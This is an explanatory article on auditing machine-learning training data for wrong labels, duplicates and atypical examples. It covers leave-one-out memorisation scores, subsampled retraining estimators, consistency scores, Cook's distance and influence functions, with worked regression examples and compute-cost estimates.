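# Auditing training data with leave-one-out influence and memorisation scores

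## What an audit of training data looks for, and what leave-one-out measures

Supervised learning is a type of machine learning in which a computer program, called a model, learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "truck". Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to make its average error on these examples (the loss) small. The goal is for the model to correctly label inputs outside the training set.

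Labels come from people, captions or search queries, and some are wrong. An audit of training data is a search for the examples worth checking. Datasets often hold tens of thousands of examples or many more, so auditors usually score each example, sort by score and read from the top.

Checking whether a trained model disagrees with a label is a poor way to find wrong labels when the model is a neural network, because a network that trains long enough learns to reproduce wrong labels along with right ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two image classifiers for 40 epochs (passes over the data) on human labels of which 40% were wrong. By the end, the classifiers predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels exposed at most 1% of them. A label that the model has learned to predict is called a *fitted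 label*, and the prediction alone doesn't indicate whether it is right.

Leave-one-out measurement trains the model once with an example and once without it, then checks whether the prediction for that example changes. If the model predicts the example's label only when trained on the example, the rest of the data did not support that label.

### The kinds of example an audit may surface

Audits usually look for wrong labels, but they can also find near-duplicates and off-topic examples. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgements from 933 medical crowd workers on a public set of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases, whose diagnoses came from captions in two online atlases. After pooling the judgements and having experts review a sample, they estimated that 32% of the images had label errors, 21% were near-duplicates and 4% were off-topic,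 such as an X-ray or a slide of text. The workers agreed less about label errors than about the other two problems, even though they were asked only whether the diagnosis was *clearly* wrong. The reference judgements that researchers use to score an audit can therefore be uncertain too.

Some of that uncertainty comes from ambiguous examples, for which more than one label is defensible. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid three workers to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. All three workers agreed on only 60% of the images. Carelessness explains part of the disagreement, but some trucks also look like cars at 32 by 32 pixels.

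An atypical example has the right label but resembles few others in the training set. A class such as "bird" mixes many species, viewpoints and backgrounds, and a dataset may contain only one picture of a particular combination. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that research on memorisation often lumps such examples together with errors. The distinction matters because an auditor will normally want to keep atypical examples and correct or remove errors.

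Leave-one-out can miss wrong labels on duplicated examples. If two copies of a photograph have the same label, removing one leaves the other in the training data, and the model may predict exactly as before. Both copies then get a low score, even if their label is wrong.

### How labels go wrong

To test an audit, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They often take a dataset with trusted labels and corrupt the labels according to a transition matrix, a table of probabilities whose entry T(i, j) is the chance that an example of true class i ends up with label j.

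*Symmetric noise* spreads label errors evenly across the wrong classes. With K classes and noise rate ε, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the other labels with probability ε/(K − 1). At 20% noise over ten classes, a truck has a 2.2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels. *Asymmetric noise* concentrates the errors on particular classes, often similar ones. A common version pairs the classes and swaps labels within each pair. If trucks are paired with automobiles, the 20% of trucks with wrong labels are all labelled as automobiles.

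Under the symmetric rule, about 36 trucks keep the label "truck" for every one relabelled "automobile", compared with only four under the paired rule. A model trained without one particular mislabelled truck is therefore more likely to call it an automobile in the paired case, because many other trucks carry the same mistake. The prediction for that truck then depends less on whether it was in the training data, which makes the error harder to detect with leave-one-out.

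Human errors are less regular than either rule. The CIFAR-10N labels, collected by Wei and colleagues, come in several versions. A majority vote of the three workers was wrong for 9% of images, and a single worker's label was wrong for 17–18%. A deliberately bad version, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, has 40% errors. Wei and colleagues found that most confusions were rare and roughly even, but a few pairs of classes accounted for many mistakes. They put swaps between truck and automobile at roughly 25–30%. Errors also depended on the individual image, not only its class (instance-dependent noise). Methods for training on noisy labels consistently performed differently on these human labels than on synthetic ones, so a good result on symmetric noise is limited evidence about how a method will handle human labels.

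### How to tell whether an audit works

A score that ranks examples and a rule that flags them need different performance measures. Rankings are usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

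*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are actually mislabelled, and *recall* is the share of all mislabelled examples that are flagged. On the 40% version of CIFAR-10N, one of Li, Fan and colleagues' detectors had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97. In a sample of 5,000 images with about 2,010 mislabelled, that means it would catch roughly 1,450 errors and wrongly flag about 45 correct labels.

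Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 wrong labels in a cleaner set of 5,000 images and raise about 73 false alarms, so about half of the reviewer's time would go on correct labels. The AUC would stay the same, because it compares one wrong label with one right label, however many there are of each. An auditor planning the review therefore needs the precision at a realistic error rate as well as the AUC.

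### Influence and the memorisation score

Write S for a training set of n examples, A for the training procedure and h for the model that the procedure produces. The *leave-one-out influence* of training example i on any example (x, y) is the change in the chance of a matching prediction:

infl(A, S, i, (x, y)) = Pr[h(x) = y after training on S] − Pr[h(x) = y after training on S without i]

The second example may come from the training set or from a test set. When it is example i itself, the influence becomes the *memorisation score*, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, was the first to define formally:

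mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S without i]

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) also calls the memorisation score *self-influence*. Other researchers use that term more loosely, for estimates of an example's effect on its own loss or prediction, usually made without retraining. Many of these estimates are meant to approximate the memorisation score.

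Some invented figures show how to read it.

| Training example | Chance of predicting its label, trained with it | Trained without it | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a truck, labelled "truck" | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blurred vehicle, labelled "truck" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cat, labelled "chair" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The same cat, but the training procedure fails to fit it | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

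*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains the memorisation score with the example of a cat labelled as a chair. A model can learn this odd pairing if it is trained on that example, but would not learn it from the rest of the data.

A score near 1 means that the model's prediction for an example depends almost entirely on whether that example was in the training data. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled images among those with estimated scores near 1, and clearly typical images among those with scores near 0.

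A score near 0.5 means the model depends partly on the example to predict its label. Often, a model trained on the rest of the data still predicts the label in about half of the training runs, as with the blurred vehicle. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling a label memorised, but the definition does not set a cut-off. A score is negative if seeing an example makes its own label less likely, though Feldman expects this to be rare for practical training methods.

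A score near 0 usually means that the other examples already support the label, but it can also mean that the model never fitted the label, as in the last row of the table. An auditor should therefore look at both probabilities and not only at their difference. For models that fit nearly all their training examples, the first probability is close to 1, so the score is close to the chance that a model trained without the example doesn't predict the example's given label.

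The score is defined with probabilities because training a neural network involves chance. The parameters start from random values, and the examples usually arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models, which may disagree about difficult inputs. Suppose the model predicts an image's label in half of all runs, whether or not the image is in the training set. The image's true score is 0, but an auditor who trained only one model with the image and one without would record a score of 1 or −1 half of the time. Averaging over many runs reduces this error. The resulting score describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, not any single trained model.

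Feldman showed that the average memorisation score, taken over all training examples and over draws of the dataset, equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data (strictly, the accuracy on new data of models trained on one example fewer). The network that Feldman and Zhang trained on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, classified 76% of test images correctly. If such a network fits all of its training labels, the average memorisation score must be about 0.24, even if every label in the dataset is correct. High scores are therefore normal on hard tasks, and an audit needs other evidence to tell wrong labels from rare examples.

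### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

Fitting a straight line to points shows the same idea without randomness or retraining. Least squares gives the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual e is the observed value minus the value on the line (the fitted value).

Suppose a dataset has five points with x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. The first four lie on the line y = x, and the last y value should have been 4 but somebody recorded it as 0. Least squares gives the line 0.8 + 0.2x. The residuals at x = 3 and x = 4 are 1.6 and −1.6, so their size doesn't distinguish the correct point from the corrupted one. The corrupted point has pulled the line towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller.

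*Leverage*, written h in regression, measures this pull. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) defines it as the rate at which a point's fitted value moves when its observed value moves. With one predictor it is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the x values. Points far from the mean have more leverage, and the y values play no part.

Leverage also gives the leave-one-out answer. Remove point i, fit the line to the others, and note the value p that this line predicts at x_i. Now put the point back with p as its observed value. It sits exactly on the line, so the fit does not change. Then move the observed value from p to the real y_i. By the definition of leverage, the fitted value moves by h_i(y_i − p). The ordinary residual is what remains of the original distance, e_i = (1 − h_i)(y_i − p), and so

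leave-one-out residual = y_i − p = e_i / (1 − h_i)

Nobody has to fit the line again. Applied to the five points, the formula gives:

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
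| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 | −4.0 | 2.25 |

Leaving each point out in turn breaks the tie between x = 3 and x = 4. Without the last point, the line is y = x and predicts 4 at x = 4, which is 4 above the recorded value of 0. Including the point lowers the fitted value there from 4 to 1.6, a shift of 2.4 towards its label. This shift is the regression counterpart of the memorisation score. At x = 3, the shift is only about 0.7.

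A wrong label can raise the scores of correctly labelled points. The point at x = 0 is correct, but its leave-one-out residual is −2. It is at the edge of the data, so when it is left out, the corrupted point tilts the line and makes the prediction there wrong.

Duplicates make the problem worse. If the data contain a second copy of the corrupted point, each copy's leave-one-out residual shrinks from −4 to −1.6, because the other copy still pulls the fitted line towards it. The correct point at x = 3 now has the largest residual, at 2.5. An auditor who checked the points in order of residual size would examine two correct points, at x = 3 and x = 0, before either error.

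### Cook's distance

The last column of the table shows the ancestor of these audits. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed to measure how far the whole set of estimated coefficients moves when an analyst deletes one observation. The distance is

D_i = (t_i² / k) × h_i / (1 − h_i)

where k is the number of coefficients (two for a line) and t_i is the residual divided by its estimated standard error. The first factor is large when the observed value fits the model badly, and the second when the point has a strong pull. Everything in the formula comes from the one fit to the full data.

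Cook judged the size of a distance by comparing it with the confidence region around the estimates, which is the range of coefficient values that are plausible given the data. Deleting the corrupted point above moves the line to the edge of a 75% region. Cook wrote that in an uncomplicated analysis, the estimates should stay well within a region of about 10%, whichever point is deleted.

Analysts used Cook's distance to find observations worth checking for errors, and to notice where a conclusion rested on so little data that they should collect more. One of Cook's examples was a regression of US employment from 1947 to 1962 on six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest standardised residual and 1962 had the most leverage, but 1951 had the largest distance. Cook pointed out that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. The distance alone could not show whether the 1951 figure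 was a mistake, since either an unusual observed value or unusual inputs can make the distance large.

According to Cook (2011), in *Cook's Distance*, few statisticians or scientists realised before 1975 that a single observation could reverse the conclusion of an analysis. Cook's distance was first prompted by data from an experiment on how much of a drug the livers of 19 rats absorbed. Body weight and dose had statistically significant effects when all the rats were included, but removing one particular rat left no significant effects.

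In regression, leave-one-out checks take almost no extra computation. Neural networks have no equally exact shortcut. Feldman and Zhang estimate that directly measuring every memorisation score for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs.

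## Scoring every example by retraining on random subsets

Exact memorisation scores take millions of training runs because each example needs its own set of models trained without it. Estimating one score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so a dataset of n examples takes n/σ². For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about 100 runs per example and 5 million in total. Each model leaves out only one example, so it can't show the effect of leaving out any other.

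Feldman and Zhang's *subsampled estimator* reduces the number of training runs by leaving out many examples at once. A model trained on a random 70% of 50,000 examples leaves out 15,000, so it counts as a run without each of those examples and a run with each of the other 35,000. A few thousand such models are enough to score the whole dataset.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of the n examples.
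2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. Run every model on all n examples, including those it did not train on, and record whether its prediction matches the example's label.
4. For each example, take the share of matches among the models that trained on it, and subtract the share of matches among the models that did not.

Step 4 gives the estimated memorisation score. The auditor can use the same models to estimate the influence of a training example on a test example. To do this, the auditor records whether each model gets the test example right, then compares the models trained with the training example to those trained without it.

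Here are invented results for ten models, where each of three examples happens to be in seven of the ten subsets. "Match" means the model predicts the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong.

| Model | Clear truck, labelled "truck" | Blurred vehicle, labelled "truck" | Cat, labelled "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in, match | in, match | out, miss |
| 2 | in, match | out, match | in, match |
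| 3 | out, match | in, match | in, match |
| 4 | in, match | in, match | in, match |
| 5 | in, match | out, miss | in, match |
| 6 | out, match | in, match | out, miss |
| 7 | in, match | in, match | in, match |
| 8 | in, match | in, miss | in, match |
| 9 | in, match | out, miss | in, match |
| 10 | out, match | in, match | out, miss |
| **Score** | 7/7 − 3/3 = 0 | 6/7 − 1/3 = 0.52 | 7/7 − 0/3 = 1 |

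With so few models, the middle score is very rough. If one more of the three models that did not train on the blurred vehicle had classified it as a truck, the score would have dropped from 0.52 to 0.19.

The average of many differences equals the difference between two averages, so the auditor can estimate the two averages from separate groups of models, without training pairs of models on subsets that differ only in example i. A random subset that includes example i consists of i and m − 1 random others, so the subsets without it should strictly have m − 1 examples instead of m. Feldman and Zhang ignore this because one example out of tens of thousands makes almost no difference to a model, and drawing both groups from the same set of models halves the number of runs.

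The estimate is the average leave-one-out score within random subsets of size m, which differs slightly from the leave-one-out score on the full dataset. A smaller training set gives each label less support from other examples, so scores tend to be higher. When Feldman and Zhang trained their CIFAR-100 networks on 70% of the data, test accuracy fell from 76% to 72.3%, which would raise the average score from about 0.24 to about 0.28. Subsampling helps a little with duplicates, since some models that leave out an example also leave out its copy.

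### How accurate the estimates are

Feldman and Zhang prove a limit on the error that holds for any dataset and any training procedure. The expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + exp(−pt/16)/2, where p = min(m/n, 1 − m/n)

Each example splits the models into those trained with it and those trained without it, and p is the expected share of models in the smaller group. At m = 0.7n, the smaller group is the models trained without the example, so p is 0.3. The first two terms account for the error from estimating probabilities with a limited number of runs. The third accounts for the risk that one group has far fewer models than expected. It shrinks so fast as t grows that it only matters when t is small.

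Taking the square root puts the limit on the same scale as the score. The last column below gives the standard deviation for an example whose label the models always predict when they train on it and predict half the time when they don't.

| Number of models (t) | Limit on the error at m = 0.7n | Standard deviation for the half-and-half example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
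| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

The limit has to hold in the worst case, and many examples have much smaller errors. If models always predict an example's label after training on it and never otherwise, the results don't vary within either group of runs, so the estimate has no sampling error.

Dataset size affects the formula only through the ratio m/n. At a fixed ratio, 4,000 models therefore score a million examples as accurately as 50,000, although each model takes longer to train. With the exact method, both the number of runs and the length of each run grow with the dataset.

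A larger subset size m brings the estimate closer to the full-data score but leaves fewer models trained without each example. Feldman and Zhang used m = 0.7n throughout, with 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A peer reviewer of their paper asked why they had not chosen 0.5n. The formula suggests that 0.5n would have made little difference to the error. With 4,000 models, the limit is 0.032 at half the data and 0.035 at 70%. It rises to 0.053 at 90% and to 0.26 at 99%, where only about 40 models are trained without each example.

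### The link to Shapley values

The subset size also connects the method to the *Shapley value*, a way of dividing credit among players in a cooperative game. Here the players are training examples, and the quantity to divide is the accuracy of the trained model, either on a test set or on a single example. Write U(S) for the expected accuracy after training on a set S. Then

Shapley value of i = (1/n) × Σ over k from 1 to n of [the average of U(S ∪ i) − U(S) over all sets S of k − 1 other examples]

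If U is accuracy on example i itself, the part in square brackets is the subsampled memorisation score at m = k. The Shapley value is therefore the average of these scores over all subset sizes, from a single example to the full dataset, while the leave-one-out score uses only the largest size.

Feldman and Zhang remark that their score at m = n/2 is closely related to the Shapley value, because a subset drawn at random from all possible subsets nearly always contains about half of the examples. However, averaging equally over all subsets gives the *Banzhaf value*, not the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) places both values in a family called semivalues, which differ only in how much weight they give to each subset size.

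In a dataset of four examples, the three not being scored form one set of size zero, three of size one, three of size two and one of size three. The Shapley value gives each size a quarter of the weight. The Banzhaf value gives each set an eighth, so sizes one and two get three-eighths each. With 50,000 examples, almost all of the Banzhaf weight falls on sets whose size is within a few hundred of 25,000, whereas the Shapley value gives sets of 500 examples as much total weight as sets of 25,000. A subsampled score at m = n/2 therefore estimates the Banzhaf value well, but not necessarily the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is arguably more useful for an audit, since a model trained on 500 images makes many mistakes that the real model would not.

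Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value with the same comparison between models trained with an example and models trained without it. They also show that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue for which reusing every model to score every example in this way is efficient.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, use only the models that did not train on the example. For a training set of a given size, they define the consistency of an example (x, y) as

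C_n(x, y) = Pr[h(x) = y after training on n random examples that do not include (x, y)]

Their *consistency score*, or C-score, is the average of this probability over different values of n. At a single n, it is the share that Feldman and Zhang subtract in the last step of their algorithm. If the models fit all of their training labels, the memorisation score is one minus the C-score at that n, so the two scores rank examples in opposite orders.

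Memorisation and consistency scores can disagree when the models don't fit a label. If the training procedure fails to learn a cat labelled "chair", the example has a low memorisation score, but its consistency is also close to 0, which puts it among the most suspicious examples. Consistency, the held-out half of the memorisation score, is therefore a useful second column in an audit, and it requires no extra computation.

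Computing the C-score directly would be even less practical than computing exact memorisation scores. With 1,000 subsets for every example and every training set size, CIFAR-10 would require more than 2 trillion models. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 models at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each model to help score every example it had not seen. This still required 18,000 models per dataset.

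Jiang and colleagues used several subset sizes because a single size can hide differences between examples. With 90% of the data, models get most CIFAR-10 images right, so the easy and fairly easy images have almost the same score. With very little data, the hard and fairly hard images are difficult to separate. The single size that best reproduced the full ranking was 10% for MNIST (a simple set of handwritten digits), 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40–50% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they had the resources for only one size and chose 70%.

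Even models trained on 90% of the data rarely predicted the given label for the lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On some of these images, the models did worse than random guessing because training on the rest of the dataset led them to predict a different label. Jiang and colleagues looked at some of them and found images that seemed mislabelled, but also ambiguous and unusual ones, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle.

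### Whether the scores can be reproduced

Feldman and Zhang computed CIFAR-100 scores twice, each time from 2,000 new runs of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network. For each threshold, they compared the two lists of examples scoring above it using the Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The memorisation scores were highly consistent. Agreement fell only for thresholds near 1, where the lists are so short that a few changes have a large effect on the similarity, even though the scores hardly differed.

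The influence of training examples on test examples was less consistent. At a threshold of 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each run's pairs were also selected by the other. At around 0.1, agreement was clearly lower. Feldman and Zhang attribute this mostly to selection bias, because choosing the largest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 memorisation scores but millions of pairs of training and test images from the same class, so chance produces many more false pairs than false memorisation scores.

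Agreement between two runs shows that the estimates are precise, but not that they match the exact leave-one-out scores. A reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper called a direct comparison necessary but admitted that it could be hard. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) later made one on a small scale in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*. They chose 150 CIFAR-100 images at random, retrained a network once without each image, and compared the results with subsampled scores from 250 models. The correlation was 0.76, or 0.71 for the rankings. With only one run per image, the leave-one-out scores were very noisy, which probably lowered the correlation. The test supports the estimator in general, but it is too small and noisy to show how far off individual scores may be.

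Different networks tend to give similar scores. Feldman and Zhang found large overlaps between the examples memorised by ResNet50 and by three other architectures, though scores differed more when the networks differed more in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared C-scores from four networks on CIFAR-10 and found rank correlations above 0.91. These results may not carry over to very different models, because all the networks tested were convolutional and process images in similar ways.

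An example's score can depend heavily on the rest of the dataset. Kozal and colleagues scored images from the same ten CIFAR-100 classes after training networks on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes. More of these images scored near 1 when the networks were trained on more classes. The average score was below 0.2 after training on half of CIFAR-10, but above 0.4 after training on the same number of images from 50 classes of CIFAR-100. A threshold that works for one dataset may therefore flag far too many examples or too few in another.

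### Why retraining only the last layer fails

Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and the last layer uses these numbers to choose a class. Retraining only the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, so Feldman and Zhang tested it as a shortcut. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, saved its representation of each image, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets of these representations.

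Each run was 720 times faster, but the scores were useless for finding memorised examples. Only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when Feldman and Zhang retrained the full network.

The shortcut fails because the original network had already trained on every image and its label, including the images later left out. Suppose one of them was a cat labelled "chair". To fit that label, the network learned a representation of the cat that resembles its representations of chairs. A new last layer trained without the cat will then classify it as a chair too, because it has learned from the chairs. The cat's memorisation score is therefore close to 0, as if the rest of the data supported its label.

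The test accuracies are also evidence of the leak. Full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%, as expected with less data. The new last layers were also trained on only 70%, but they reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.9% of the original network trained on all the data.

The shortcut found 457 pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.15, but in most pairs Feldman and Zhang could see no resemblance between the two images. They conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. An auditor should check where a saved representation came from. A representation learned from other data, without these labels, would not have this leak, but the scores would then describe only the new last layer, not a fully trained network.

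### What a retraining audit costs

One reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper asked whether the method could help audit datasets, but thought it too slow for finding outliers compared with existing methods. The total compute required is roughly the number of models multiplied by the compute needed to train one.

Feldman and Zhang trained on P100s, an older type of graphics processor (GPU). One epoch of ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 took a minute and a half, so a run of 160 epochs took four hours, and 4,000 runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The 5 million runs needed for exact scores would take 20 million GPU-hours. On ImageNet, each model needed eight GPUs for about 50 hours, so all 2,000 models took about 800,000 GPU-hours. Newer GPUs are much faster, but current datasets and models are also larger.

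For a more recent example, consider the 2.2 million examples that developers used to fine-tune OLMo3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. *LoRIF*, a method for approximating influence without retraining, has to compute how the model's loss on each example depends on its parameters, which is also most of the work in one epoch of training. According to *LoRIF* (2026), this took about 68 hours on one H200, a far more powerful GPU than the P100, with each example cut to 1,024 tokens (word pieces). That gives a rough budget for retraining:

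| Audit | Models | Share of data per model | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 4,000 | 70% | 16,000 (P100) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 4,000 | 70% | 3,000 (P100) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2,000 | 70% | 800,000 (P100) |
| OLMo3-7B fine-tuning data, one epoch | 4,000 | 70% | 190,000 (H200) |
| OLMo3-7B fine-tuning data, one epoch | 500 | 50% | 17,000 (H200) |

The smallest OLMo3 budget would keep 100 GPUs busy for about a week. This is probably an underestimate, since training also has to update the parameters and often takes more than one epoch. The same calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples gives about 90,000 GPU-hours for 500 models. To test its method, *LoRIF* retrained GPT2-small, a much smaller language model, five times on each of 100 random halves of the data, or 500 times in total. For the two large models, it used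 the developers' published versions for lack of resources to train its own.

The table also shows the simplest way to save time, which is to use a smaller network. ResNet18 takes about a fifth as long as ResNet50, and on CIFAR-100 the two memorise largely the same examples.

### How recent studies reduce the cost

Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and researchers still use them. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) takes its CIFAR-100 memorisation scores from this release. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the published scores with new ones from a different network. Comparing against published scores is a good way to test a method that needs less computation, but the scores don't help anyone who needs to audit a different dataset.

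Some studies train fewer models. Kozal and colleagues used 250, each on a random half of the data. The error is then at most about 0.13 by Feldman and Zhang's formula, and the standard deviation for a half-and-half example is about 0.045. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses only 100 models per set of scores because of limited computing power. That is enough for the study's comparisons of averages over many examples, but the ranking of individual examples in the middle of the range will be unreliable.

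Jiang and colleagues measured how many models are needed for a stable ranking. They computed C-scores from one half of their models and compared them with scores from smaller samples of the other half. At a single subset size, they needed 512 models to reach a correlation above 0.95. With nine subset sizes, 64 models per size (576 in total) gave a good correlation. With all 1,000 models per size in each half, the correlation was 0.9996. An auditor who only needs a ranking could stop at about 500 models, an eighth of what Feldman and Zhang used for CIFAR-100.

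*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trains 100 models on random 80% subsets and scores only images that contain a digit deliberately made rare in the data. It measures the change in loss instead of the change in correct predictions. The scores average 2.41, but the highest is 80.38. Loss has no upper limit, so Feldman and Zhang's error formula does not apply, and a few extreme runs can dominate an example's score.

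In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels and scored only those, using what they call "a modest number of models". They compared the full class probabilities from models trained with and without each example, which uses more information from each run than checking only whether the predicted label matches the assigned one.

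Scoring fewer examples doesn't by itself reduce the number of training runs, because each model already helps score every example. It can reduce the number if the selected examples are easier to score. In *Why Train More?*, Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that infer whether an example was in a model's training data. These attacks also rely on comparing models trained with and without the example. They proved that the number of models needed falls as the example's memorisation score rises. In their experiments, fewer than 20 models were enough for a nearly perfect attack on highly memorised examples, while random examples often took more than 200.

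An auditor could work in stages. After 100 runs at m = 0.7n, about 30 models will have left out any given example. If none of the 30 predicts its label, the true chance that a model trained without the example would do so is probably below 10%, and a reviewer can examine the example without waiting for more runs. Further runs could keep all the clear cases in the training set and each leave out a random half of the uncertain ones. Each model would then train on nearly all the data, so the new scores would be closer to the exact leave-one-out scores.

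In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks memorise when learning to detect prostate tumours in ordinary stained slides and in infrared images of tissue. They ranked the training images by difficulty, using signs such as how late the network learned an image and how often it later forgot it. They then removed the hardest 5% together, retrained, and checked how much accuracy on those images fell. By this measure, the networks trained on stained slides memorised more.

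Removing all the hard images together requires only one extra model for each model trained on the full data, but it gives a single result for the whole group, so it can't show which images have wrong labels. Similar, correctly labelled images may also look memorised when they are all removed, even if the network could predict each one after training on the others.

*ModelPred* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network to predict the parameters a model would have after training on a given subset. Once this network works, an auditor can use it instead of retraining to compare many subsets with and without an example, with almost no further computation. However, the network must first learn from many real training runs, and it has to output every parameter of the model, which becomes impractical for large models.

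*GUDA* (2026) takes a fully trained image generator and trains it further to forget one group of training images. On CIFAR-10, this took about 2 hours, compared with 208 for retraining without each group. As with the last-layer shortcut, the starting model was already trained on those images, so the result depends on how completely the extra training removes their effect.

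## Approximating the score without retraining

Even an efficient retraining audit takes hundreds of training runs, whereas an *influence function* needs only one trained model. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss around the model's parameters to estimate what those parameters would have been if a given example had been left out of training. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

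### Deriving the influence function

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training finds the parameters that minimise R. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which has the same effect as removing it. The derivation works out how far the minimum moves:

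1. At any minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The *gradient* of z's loss, written g, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. At the new minimum, the gradient of R plus ε times the gradient of z's loss must equal zero.
2. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum. After a small move Δ it is roughly HΔ, where the *Hessian* H is the table of second derivatives of R. It describes how each slope changes as each parameter moves.
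3. Therefore HΔ + εg ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g. For removal, ε is −1/n, so Δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹g.
4. Multiplying this move by the gradient of the loss on another example gives the estimated change in that example's loss.

If the other example is z itself, the result is its self-influence:

self-influence(z) = (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g

The self-influence of z estimates how much the loss on z would rise if training left it out. The memorisation score measures the fall in the probability of predicting z's label, so the two have different units, but both describe how much the model's fit to z depends on training on z. The gradient of the loss on z is large when the model fits z badly, and the inverse Hessian is large in directions where the rest of the data barely constrains the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z.

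### What the approximation misses

The five-point regression shows how accurate the estimate is. For a least-squares line, the formula depends only on a point's residual e and leverage h. It predicts that including the point shifts its own fitted value by he, while the true shift is he/(1 − h).

| x | Residual | Leverage | Estimated shift | True shift | Share of the shift captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
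| 0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 | −1.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 70% |
| 4 (corrupted) | −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −2.40 | 40% |

The estimate is too small because H is the curvature with the point still in the data. Removing the point also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the line moves further than it would if the curvature stayed at H. The derivation ignores this effect because it is negligible when ε is tiny. In linear regression, including it gives the exact answer.

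The error is largest for high-leverage points, which are the most important to find in an audit. The corrupted point still ranks first in the table, but the points at x = 0 and x = 3 tie, even though the true shift at x = 0 is almost twice that at x = 3.

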